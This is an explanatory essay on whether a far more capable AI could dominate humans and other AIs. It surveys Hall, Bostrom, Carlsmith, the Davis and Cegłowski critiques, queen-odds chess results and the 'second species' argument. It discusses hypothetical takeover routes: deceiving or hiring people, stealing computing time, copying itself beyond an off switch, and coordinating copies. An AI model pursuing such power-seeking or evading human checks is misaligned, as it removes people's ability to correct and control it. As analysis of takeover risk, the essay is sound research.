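# Power asymmetry between a dominant AI and other agents

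## What it means for one AI to dominate others

Power asymmetry between a dominant AI and other agents is a topic in AI safety that also draws on political philosophy, economics and game theory. It concerns whether, when one AI is far stronger than everyone it deals with, the weaker parties (people, companies, governments, other AI systems) could still stop it, bargain with it, or punish it for what it does. In *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of the 2007 book *Beyond AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall gave an early answer by repeating an old joke in which an eight-hundred-pound gorilla sits "anywhere he wants to." Hall expected a "hyperhuman" AI to have much the same freedom, except in its dealings with other AIs.

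Hyperhuman AI is the top level of a scale that Hall named using Greek prepositions. Hypohuman AI is below human ability. Diahuman AI is moving through the human range, better than people at some tasks and worse at others; Hall thought the field was just entering that phase in 2007. Epihuman AI comes next. Hall compares it to the ten smartest people you know, stripped of their egos and copied a hundred times each, all working on a single project, or to one very bright person with a thousand times as long for every task. Such a system could read a book in one second and complete a college course, including homework, in ten minutes. Hall estimated its earning power at $100 million or more, but judged that it could not take over the world or even one established industry, though it might stand out in a young one, as Google had.

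A hyperhuman AI is a thousand tightly integrated epihuman AIs, equivalent to a million very bright people. The term covers roughly what the philosopher Nick Bostrom and most later writers call superintelligence. Hall places its output "on the scale of the human race as a whole," which is far more than a million people, so the integration has to make up the difference. One mind that held all of science at once would save the effort that a million separate researchers spend on finding out what the others know, but Hall does not show that this would be enough.

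The scale measures how much work a system can do, while the gorilla joke is about whether anyone could stop it. Hall uses the joke to make three claims: humans alone could not constrain a hyperhuman AI, the gap between it and people would resemble the gap between species, and other AIs would constrain it. The species comparison is slightly awkward, since real gorillas, though strong, live where humans leave them room. The three claims also need not all be true together. Humans might fail to constrain such a system for reasons unrelated to how species relate, and other AIs might not constrain it, or might constrain only one another.

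### Power, intelligence and will

In Max Weber's definition of power, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* presents as the classic one, a powerful actor is in a position "to carry out his own will despite resistance." Other philosophers define power without mentioning resistance. For Thomas Hobbes, it is a person's present means to some future good, and for Hannah Arendt, it is people's ability to act in concert. *The Grammar of Social Power* (2021) combines the two ideas by defining an agent's social power as its capacity to get outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others. The power of an AI that relies on people to generate its electricity and replace its chips depends partly on their cooperation, however clever it is.

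Having power also differs from being well off. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper on people who act on an AI's advice, requires a measure of power to track "steering, not luck", meaning the ability to change outcomes, regardless of how good the available outcomes already are. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines a person's power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, whichever goals the person has. So if a stronger agent arranges a good life for someone without asking, that person may be well off but powerless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies this idea to humanity as a whole. People might stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any practical means of challenging decisions or revising the arrangements under which AI operates. Delegating work to machines is not enough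 to cause this, because people who delegate normally keep the means to take the work back.

Intelligence is one source of power among several. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes sharply between the two. It defines power as "the ability to modify one's environment," and observes that modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. This definition is wider than Weber's because it doesn't require an opponent. A bulldozer driver in an empty desert has plenty of power in this sense, even if he couldn't overcome someone who resisted him. But intelligence and power are distinct under either definition. Hall's epihuman AI, for example, outworks any living individual but still cannot capture an established industry.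 How much power an agent gains from extra intelligence is an empirical question that can't be settled by definition.

An AI can have the power to dominate others without the will to use it. In a February 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith lists the conditions an AI must meet before it would try to seize control. It must act on plans and care about results in the world over a long enough period for the new power to be useful. It must also prefer its best attempt to its best peaceful alternative, after allowing for the chance of failure and anything it dislikes about the steps involved. But the more power an AI has, the less motive it needs. If it could take over easily and by many different routes, most of this calculation would no longer matter, and a slight preference for having control would be enough.

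Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, make the same distinction for states. They use "trampling" to mean that a country with a huge lead in AI threatens the survival of its adversaries, and they examine how the United States could show in advance that it would not trample anyone even if it could. One difficulty they discuss is that a government's aims change, so its aims today are weak evidence of what it will want once nobody can resist it.

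Hall also saw that motive matters, and ended the chapter by asking what a hyperhuman AI would want. *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a later chapter of the same book, argues hopefully that people have become better by becoming smarter, and that AIs would improve further in the same way. That hope fails if an AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals give no weight, or the wrong weight, to what humans want.

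### Dominance, rivals and decisive advantage

A dominant AI would win a conflict with every other agent it faces, singly or combined. Political philosophers use the related word "domination" for power that is both unconstrained and unjust, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018). Philip Pettit and other "neorepublicans," who think of freedom as the absence of a master, hold that a slave owner who never interferes with a slave still dominates the slave, because he could interfere. Dominance in the plain sense also depends on capacity, but it doesn't imply injustice, so a dominant AI could be gentle or idle.

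The words "or combined" raise what Keith Dowding calls the coalition problem. For any agent, some group of others could always stop it if they all acted together. The students in a lecture hall could drive out the professor, but each has good reason to expect the rest to stay seated. Frank Lovett proposes counting only "latent teams," groups that have already solved the problem of acting together or are just about to. An AI that all of humanity could defeat by acting together is not dominant on the strict definition, but it may do as it likes anyway if humanity doesn't organise in time.

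Dominance also depends on who is competing and over what. Dorothea Gädeke imagines a mugger who has just escaped from slavery in the American South and whose victim is an elderly slaveholder. With nobody else around, the mugger can take the old man's wallet, but he will probably lose his freedom within a month if the slaveholder has the legal system behind him. Gädeke uses the case to argue that domination rests more on social standing than on strength in a single encounter. It is also a reason to specify the opponent and the contest when calling any agent dominant, since an AI might win every contest over computer networks and still lose one over power stations.

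A rival is another AI strong enough to seriously harm the dominant one, even if it would lose. Hall's exception requires such rivals. A world full of much weaker AIs would not provide them, and it is an open question whether anything else would.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to secure one's preferred outcomes against all opposition and to keep that position. Bostrom's 2014 definition, which Carlsmith quotes, requires enough advantage "to achieve complete world domination" and does not mention keeping it. Patell and Guest use a version that requires the holder to sustain its position indefinitely, and they are not at all sure that anyone could reach it. The holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, below the level it would regard as a disaster. So an AI that could beat all its enemies together, but only by losing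 most of its data centres, would be dominant without having a decisive strategic advantage. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, and domination may be much harder to achieve than a credible threat of destruction.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain such an advantage the "dominance doctrine". The leader could easily disable its opponents' defences and then maintain an order that no one can challenge, according to this doctrine. Its believers assume that the state or company that builds the AI will keep control of it and so hold the advantage. If the builder loses control, the AI may hold the advantage instead.

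*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces would qualify. An AI with a decisive advantage would not create a singleton if it never took charge of anything. The nations of the world could also form one by agreement, without any of them ever having held a decisive lead.

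### How one agent can constrain another

A constraint is anything another agent can do that makes an option costlier or less rewarding. It need not make the option impossible. Laws against child abuse leave a violent parent physically able to hit a child, but they put a price on it. The main kinds are these:

- Harm: the weaker agent can injure the stronger one, or threaten to, as a small nuclear state can with a large one. This is the constraint that a decisive strategic advantage would remove.
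- Obstruction: an agent can block an option without hurting anybody, as a lock or a firewall does. Pettit distinguishes removing an option (crushing someone's bicycle) from replacing it with a worse one (slashing the tyre, so that the owner can ride only after a repair), and a weak agent will more often manage the slashed tyre.
- Withheld help: where the stronger agent depends on others for labour, energy, information or permission, they can refuse, as workers do in a strike.
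- Exit: an agent can leave and take its contribution with it, provided it has somewhere to go. Nineteenth-century labour radicals complained that a worker could quit any particular boss but could not earn a living without having one.
- Moral claim: an agent can appeal to what the stronger one already values or respects. A homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet has far less of this protection than a professor facing a room of resentful students, although the numbers are against both of them.

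A weaker agent that can harm or obstruct a stronger one has leverage whatever the stronger one wants. Refusing to help or leaving gives it leverage only if the stronger agent needs something the weaker one supplies. Moral claims work only if the stronger agent's values give them weight, so they are least useful against a misaligned AI.

Pettit would give moral claims little weight even if the powerful agent listened kindly, because he thinks domination shrinks only when something outside that agent restrains it. Melvin Rogers, who writes on Black American political thinkers of the nineteenth century, objects that outside checks are necessary but cannot by themselves repair a society that denies the worth of some of its members. Pettit's point is hard to dismiss for those who face a much stronger AI, since a good disposition can change if nothing holds it in place. But where no outside checks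 remain, the weaker agents can rely only on the AI's disposition.

A singleton would be the extreme case. Bostrom observes that when a single state goes bad, competitors may overtake it, neighbours may invade, some of its people may emigrate, and the example of better-run societies may inspire reform. None of these checks would operate in a bad singleton, because each requires somebody on the outside. Bostrom adds that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within itself to reduce the danger, though the singleton would decide how long that variety lasted.

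## How far greater intelligence gives power over others

Hall's claim that humans alone could not constrain a hyperhuman AI assumes that a large enough lead in intelligence becomes a lead in power. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A more intelligent agent makes better plans, invents better technology and is better at persuading people.
2. It can turn these advantages into resources and force.
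3. It can do so faster than its opponents can respond.

People who accept the argument often cite human dominance over other species as evidence for all three premises, but each can fail separately. A chess prodigy may never turn the talent into money. A company may grow rich from a clever invention and still be unable to stop a government from breaking it up.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises them as improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Strength in one could lead to the others, since an AI that was very good at AI research could build itself the social skills it lacked. Bostrom calls an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities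 of the rest of the world. The list therefore describes what being far ahead would consist of, but gives no independent reason to think that any AI would get there.

### Power without opponents

Bostrom treats power over nature separately from power over other agents. He measures power over nature against a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". A set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if a patient agent, alert to the risks of extinction and facing no intelligent opposition, could use it to colonise and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe. The agent can start without starships, as long as it can survive and keep acquiring the capabilities it lacks. An agent well below the threshold tends to die out, while one above it will almost certainly keep gaining capabilities until they reach an extremely high level.

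Bostrom also estimates how much computation such an agent could eventually control. Very fast probes could reach about 10²⁰ stars, and machinery built around each star could perform about 10⁴⁷ operations a second, for a total of 10⁶⁷ a second. A typical star shines steadily for about 10¹⁸ seconds, which allows 10⁸⁵ operations overall. Simulating one human brain for a hundred years might take 10²⁷ operations, so this would be enough for 10⁵⁸ simulated lives.

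The threshold is low. Bostrom thinks that present-day humanity is already above it, and that people with stone axes and fire may have been above it 20,000 years ago. This makes it a poor guide to whether an AI could defeat anyone. Humanity exceeds the threshold but is still not colonising galaxies, because it is neither united nor very patient. An AI could be well above the threshold and still lose to opponents who switched it off soon after it was built. The threshold does suggest that an AI wouldn't have to be far above the human level to achieve a great deal once all opposition had ended.

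Even then, some limits would remain, and the firmest are physical laws. Bostrom estimates that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of range, and that probes at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 2 × 10²⁰. Extra intelligence could not raise the second number much further.

Experiments also take time. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, points out in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, that running faster only saves time, since a machine ten times slower can do the same things if you wait ten times as long. Speed also shortens only the thinking. Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, with four spent thinking and six spent waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. A mind a million times faster would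 still need slightly more than six years. A better mind, rather than just a faster one, might choose its experiments well enough to need fewer of them, but nobody knows how many fewer.

Chaotic systems such as the weather limit foresight because small measurement errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, they grow about a thousandfold in twenty days, so each thousandfold improvement in measurement precision extends the forecast by only about twenty days. But this limits prediction more than it limits power, because an agent that can act often can correct its course as it goes, much as a cyclist stays upright without predicting every wobble.

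An AI would also depend on machines and energy. In the Idle Words talk *Superintelligence* (2016), which attacked Bostrom's book, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argued that intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation more than to single minds. If you stranded Intel's greatest chip designers on a desert island, he said, it would be centuries before they could make microchips again. Bostrom thinks this dependence would not last, because one pliable human accomplice could do the physical work an AI needed to start building its own equipment.

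Both could be right. The accomplice is useful because he can use laboratories, couriers and power stations that millions of other people keep running. An AI that turned on those people before machines could maintain themselves would lose all of that. Until then, its dependence gives people some leverage, and a patient AI would have a reason to behave well.

### Chess at a queen's disadvantage

Odds chess, in which the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces, shows how large a material disadvantage superior skill can overcome. Versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program far stronger than any human, have played a million such games against people, according to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. In one run of games against players rated above 2400, Leela started without a knight and won 164, drew five and lost none. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*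 (2024) reports that a significant share of chess enthusiasts still lose when Leela starts without its queen, especially in fast games.

In the best-documented test, in early 2026, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds bots on his home computers, offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela played without its queen and the human without a knight, and each side generally had three minutes per game. On the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns and a knight three, Leela began each game six pawns behind. Kaufman calls this a position in which a player could reasonably resign. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, against mostly international masters.

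Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 further games on these terms before Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize by 20 to 14. Xiong had a losing record on his first day and had practised a lot against the queen-odds bots. The runner-up, Felix Xie, lost 25 to 32. Two others scored around 30% or a little more, and everyone else scored well below that.

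The extra second mattered because beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Leela often steered towards closed positions, where the human could see no way to win without giving material back. It performed over a hundred rating points worse with the extra second, though the players' growing experience may explain part of the drop. Kaufman is sure that each added minute would weaken Leela's results further. The extra material should win the game with accurate play, so Leela's skill made up the deficit only to the extent that people made mistakes, which they did more often in a hurry.

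Longer games do not eliminate the effect. According to the Leela Chess Zero blog, it was obvious for decades that a master with an extra rook could beat any program at classical time limits, which allow hours per game, but an event in Jerusalem has put that in doubt. However, *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an amateur's analysis of results by size of handicap, warns that the online statistics probably overstate Leela's strength and that there are often too few games for firm conclusions.

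An AI in the open world would have some advantages that Leela lacks. Leela can only make legal moves with the pieces it has, whereas an AI facing people might develop new technology, earn money, and hire or deceive humans. Its opponents might also not know that a contest had begun. Starting with few resources could matter less than it does in chess, because the AI could quietly accumulate more before it had to fight for anything.

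But chess also suits a machine unusually well. The rules never change, both sides see the whole board, and a machine can easily play huge numbers of practice games. Practice mattered even for Leela. In the project's first year, the bots used the ordinary program with a setting called Contempt, which tunes its play for weaker opponents. Networks that volunteers later trained for specific odds were much stronger. Nobody can practise taking over a civilisation a million times, and a failed attempt could well be the last one. Outside chess, people can also take more than three seconds to respond, bring in more players, change the rules or cut off the electricity.

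### The sceptics' case

Davis's main objection is to the step from intelligence to power. Bostrom attributes humanity's enormous gain in power to a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replies that a much larger increase came earlier in evolution and had no such effect. Bostrom expects the relation of a superintelligence to humans to be roughly like that of a human to a mouse, and Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't govern them.

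This is a good objection to the idea that power rises smoothly with intelligence. One answer is that human power jumped when people became able to pass on and accumulate knowledge, and that an AI starts with that accumulated knowledge. But if power comes in jumps at particular thresholds, a further increase in intelligence will not necessarily bring another jump.

Davis also accuses Bostrom of treating a superintelligence as virtually omnipotent, able to outwit the united efforts of eight billion people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches AI risk, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom never claims that intelligence can be infinite or produce omnipotence. That seems right, and the argument doesn't depend on omnipotence. An AI only has to beat the opponents it actually meets, who may be neither united nor paying attention. The Argument's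 *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds many faults in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI and extinction, but still grants that a superintelligence could probably kill us.

A more practical suggestion from Davis is to give every machine an off switch that it cannot reach, which would cut the power or set off a small grenade. He thinks this would be easy because people build the machines. He would also keep power grids and nuclear weapons under conventional programs whose behaviour engineers understand well. These measures would directly hinder an AI from turning its intelligence into force. They work best on a robot confined to one place. If the AI is software that has copied itself elsewhere, someone has to find all the copies and decide to use the switch before it is too late.

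Cegłowski objects that greater intelligence does not always give power over others. He says Stephen Hawking could know everything about feline behaviour and still be unable to persuade his cat to get into a carrier. Einstein, whom Cegłowski describes as muscular, would have to use force and might still fail. Organised groups can fail too. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to cull emus, but the birds scattered and survived. An AI would begin on a server without a body, so it would have to persuade people to do things, and a large gap in intelligence might make people as hard for it to understand as cats are for us.

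The cat example shows that understanding a creature's mind is different from controlling what it does. But cat owners do get their cats to the vet, usually with food, a towel or a sedative, and the Australian government could have spent far more on emus if it had cared to. People are also easier to recruit than cats, since they understand language and accept money. One of Cegłowski's own stories is some evidence of this. He recalls listening to a late-night radio show about conspiracies while driving home, and pulling over, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He concluded that he was "an incredibly persuadable person".

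The most developed sceptical case starts from Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between intelligence and power. They argue that much of what power depends on lies outside any AI system. In slides on their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess, where human ability is limited by computation and machines can exceed that limit. He says writing has limits intrinsic to the task, and medical research is limited by knowledge, because the missing facts are out in the world.

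On this basis, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They restate both predictions in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). If both hold, an AI's advantages in strategy and manipulation would be modest no matter how well it did at mathematics.

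Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, objected that evolution on the African savanna never selected humans for the best possible Brier score (a measure of error in probability forecasts), so there is no reason to think people are near the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this mistakes what they mean by human ability. They include the tools people use, including AI, so they expect better AI to raise human ability too. This is reasonable as a claim about the labour market, but it works less well for a conflict between people and the AI they rely on. People would lose that part of their ability just when they needed it, unless they had other AI systems they could trust.

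Their larger point is that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and that deployment is slowed by laws, habits and organisations, which a more intelligent system can't improve by redesigning itself. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet official projections show the profession growing for decades. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, accepts much of this but argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and only weak evidence about AI.

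Adoption barriers restrain an AI that waits for permission, but they would do less against one that stole computing time or worked through a few people it had hired. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit how far ahead their argument reaches. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it is now, and say they do not know what comes after that. Hall's hyperhuman AI probably belongs to that later period.

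The sceptics' examples also tend to involve one clever individual, whereas an AI could run as many copies. A developer can copy a trained system onto every suitable computer available, while educating a person to Einstein's level takes decades and usually fails. A thousand copies can search for weaknesses in different places at once. They would still share the same blind spots, and each would need chips and electricity, so copying increases the amount of work an AI can do more reliably than it adds new kinds of ability.

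Copies with the same goals could also coordinate in a way that human conspirators can't. Bostrom imagines a hundred people, sixty of whom are able to seize power from the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then push out the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could push out the other fifteen. Each of the original hundred can see this coming and so has a reason to defend the existing rules. A unified agent has no such reason, though this advantage lasts only while its copies share the same goals.

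The chess results most directly support the reply about speed. Davis is right that a faster mind can do nothing a slower one couldn't eventually do, but in a contest the slower side may not have enough time. A government that takes months to investigate and legislate would be as short of time against an AI that acts in minutes as a person playing blitz chess. The third premise therefore depends in large part on how much time people have. Opponents would have many chances to notice an AI that needed years of experiments and construction, but few to notice one that could do most of its work inside computer networks.

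### Test scores and real work

High test scores don't necessarily mean large effects outside tests. Narayanan observes in the Knight First Amendment Institute slides that language models can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. He also cites early figures showing that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by less than one percentage point.

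The same gap appeared in a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, predicted how AI would develop up to 2026. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, his predictions about the technology proved remarkably accurate, but those about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. This is a reason for caution about confidently inferring the second premise from the first.

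Chess, exams and formal mathematics all have a definite test of success. The proof-checking language Lean, for example, can verify each step of a formal proof, so a system can try many approaches and discard the failures. No such checker exists for a legal strategy or a plan to gain influence over a government. An AI could therefore be far ahead of people in mathematics but have a much smaller lead in planning and persuasion, which the argument also depends on.

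## Why humans dominate other species

The position of humans among other animals is the most familiar case in which greater intelligence seems to have become greater power. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) gave the name "second species argument" to the worry that AI could do to humans what humans did to the rest. Carlsmith (2024), in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, offers a one-line version: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." He likes the intuition but calls it "very far from airtight logic". Spelled out, the argument runs:

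1. Humans control the fate of other animals.
2. They do so because of their superior cognitive abilities.
3. AI will exceed those abilities.
4. So AI may come to control the fate of humans.

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) draws the stronger conclusion that humans will lose control of the future and that the future will lose most of its value. The loss of value doesn't follow unless the AIs have the wrong goals, so Ngo adds the premises that the AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own and that those goals will conflict with human ones. Of all the steps, Ngo is most confident that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, and least confident that those AIs will have such goals.

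The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the same worry the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He asks whether people could stay in charge of their own affairs alongside much more intelligent machines. Unlike Hall's gorilla, which sits wherever it wants, Russell's lives at the mercy of a physically weaker relative. Campanella (2024) adds in *AI risk management navigating myths and realities* that the ancestors of gorillas started the human line by pure chance, about ten million years ago.

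Replies to sceptics also use the comparison with chimpanzees. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but still survive only because people let them. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the comparison throughout MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued that exceptionally clever people do not take over the world, so an exceptionally clever AI would not either. Yudkowsky responds that all human brains are much alike, and that the failure of the smartest chimpanzees to build rockets would have been a bad reason to think no human could walk on the Moon. The comparison is a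 good argument against claims that superhuman AI is impossible or must be harmless, but a much weaker guide to what such an AI would achieve.

The first premise is true of large land animals, with some qualifications. According to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, most researchers now accept that humans at least contributed to the disappearance of many large species during and after the last ice age, though the causes remain controversial. Very few small land animals and sea creatures went extinct then, and even now nobody has much control over the fate of rats. The third premise is a forecast about AI, so facts about animals can't support it. The analogy therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which is about causes.

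### Individual intelligence, culture and cooperation

One explanation is that each human reasons better than any other animal. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker starts from the evolutionary arms race between predators and prey. Prey evolve defences such as speed, armour or poison, and predators evolve ways around them, but each adaptation takes many generations. Humans can invent a trap or learn to detoxify a plant within one lifetime, while their prey still need many generations to respond.

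Pinker's example is how the Yanomamö hunt armadillos. They find an active burrow by the insects that hover over it, smoke it with material from old termite nests, seal the other exits where smoke escapes, and listen at the ground for movement. On one hunt, they dug several holes without success. Then a man pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it so the others could hear where the tunnel ran, and they got the armadillo on the next attempt. The vine may have been one man's idea, but the hunters had learned much of the rest from earlier generations. Pinker accepts this, and argues that know-how, language and cooperation each made the other two more valuable.

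Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, give culture far more of the credit. They think the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, but that no individual is smart enough to work out how to live in even one habitat. Their main evidence is what they call the "lost European explorer experiment". In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and the whole crew died (129 people, according to Boyd's *Culture*), mostly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for centuries, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

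A group can also lose knowledge without its members becoming less intelligent. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, more knowledgeable Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, fish spears or bows. People remembered these tools but could not make them, and the population shrank until migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced them.

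This is strong evidence that individual intelligence is not enough. It is weaker evidence of how much intelligence contributes, because the sailors and the Inuit had the same kind of brain. The comparison is also imperfect because the Netsilik lived in small groups, while Franklin had a large crew to feed, and his men may have had lead poisoning from tinned food. Intelligence may have been a prerequisite for culture. A chimpanzee would not have learned to sew a parka by spending two winters with the Netsilik. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* cites findings that cumulative culture, in which knowledge builds up over generations, emerges only after individuals pass certain thresholds of problem-solving ability.

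The timing of humans' rise to power seems to favour culture as the explanation. David Chapman writes in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the great gains of the last few thousand years came from cultural evolution rather than better brains. *The cultural evolution of technology*, by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, makes the milder claim that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals with no cultural learning, though culture produced the human ones much faster.

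Chapman probably goes too far. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro et al., 2020) examined fossils from the last four million years and found that large carnivores died out faster as the brains of human ancestors grew. Extinctions also correlated with changes in vegetation, and a correlation can't separate the effect of brain size from that of other things that grew with it, such as culture. But the finding suggests that our ancestors were dangerous competitors long before farming.

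Cooperation is the remaining candidate. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that the social life of hunter-gatherers, with its wide networks and help for people outside the family, created the conditions for teaching and specialisation. A group could then hold far more knowledge than any member had to learn. Cooperating in large numbers can't be enough to explain human dominance, since ants do that too. Yudkowsky also points out how badly people pool their thinking. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated on an online forum, led by four chess masters. Chess may be an unfair test, though, because every move has to serve one plan, whereas thousands of people can divide up a task like building a railway and easily outperform one person.

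### What the explanations predict for AI

If humans dominate other species because of individual reasoning, the danger from an AI depends more on how much better it reasons than people do, and less on how many copies of it exist. Yudkowsky uses an air conditioner to illustrate what a large gap in reasoning might look like. Somebody in 1517 who saw the design would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure and temperature are related. A much smarter AI might likewise use strategies that people couldn't recognise as strategies. However, people in 1517 had the same brains as people today and lacked five centuries of accumulated knowledge, so the example supports the cultural explanation better than it supports Yudkowsky's.

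If humans dominate other species because of culture, it is unclear whether an AI could dominate humans in the same way. An AI trained on the written record starts with more of humanity's knowledge than anyone could read. A human community can lose a skill such as kayak building when an epidemic kills its elders, whereas an AI would keep its knowledge as long as one copy survived. But humans also have culture, and a commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't. On this view, an AI could differ from humans only in speed, so the gap would not be like the one between humans and chimpanzees.

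An AI could think much faster than humans. MIRI's reply to Davis describes hypothetical AI scientists that are no better than human scientists but think a million times faster, and so could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour. They would still have to wait for experiments.

It is also unclear how much of human culture is written down. If engineers never recorded their most important skills, an AI that had read everything about chip factories might still lack those skills, just as the Polar Inuit knew what a kayak was but could not build one. The AI might have to do what Amundsen did and ask the people who knew.

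Copying does not automatically make a group more capable either. Boyd and colleagues describe models in which some individuals learn from their surroundings, which takes effort, and others avoid that effort by imitating them. Imitators do better at first, so they multiply. More of them then copy other imitators, and what they copy is more likely to be out of date because conditions have changed. This continues until imitators do no better than learners, at which point the population is no better off than one without imitation. Imitation helps the group only if it also helps create useful knowledge, for example by preserving small improvements that the next generation can build on.

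Copies of an AI would likewise have to try different things and pass on what worked. *Sharp left turn discourse* argues that the models available when it was published were poor at this, because they could accumulate knowledge only during training or within a context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. This limit may be temporary, and a model can also leave notes for its successors, as people do.

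Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would need human culture. The Go program AlphaGo first learned from a large archive of human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself and reached a far superhuman level in three days. But Go suits machines for the same reasons chess does, so this is weak evidence about whether an AI could learn to run a country the same way.

If humans dominate other species because they cooperate better, AIs could dominate humans the same way without being smarter than them. Hall's hyperhuman AI, whose strength comes from integration, fits this explanation best. *AGIs as collectives* suggests that developers may face a choice between training each AI to be more intelligent and running more copies that learn to cooperate on a larger scale. Testing a single copy's intelligence could therefore badly underestimate what the group can do. The cooperative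 explanation is also somewhat reassuring, because people, unlike gorillas, can already cooperate in the millions.

### A sample of one

With three candidate causes and only one dominant species, it is very hard to tell which cause was responsible. Pinker acknowledges a version of this problem when he says that humans are so unusual that nobody can run statistical tests across species to find out why they took this path. The obvious remedy is to look at other pairs of animals. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* compares chimpanzees with the lions and leopards that share their range. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer, but they don't control the big cats, which quite often kill them. AI Impacts gives the example of elephants, which are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any sense.

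Larger brains do seem to help animals survive, though that falls far short of giving them control over others. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out in the Late Quaternary extinctions, which removed many large animals. After controlling for body mass and ancestry, the study found that species with larger brains were more likely to survive. Their larger brains may have helped them survive human hunters.

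The smarter animal does not always win. Davis gives the elephant and the mouse as a counterexample. MIRI replies that an AI's advantages in speed and copying would be far larger than any difference between those two, so pairs of animals tell us little. This is a fair answer, but if AI is too unlike animals for elephants and mice to count against the argument, it is hard to see why humans and chimpanzees should count so heavily in its favour. Davis also points out that there is no useful measure, or even definition, of intelligence across animals, which is a problem for both sides, including his own.

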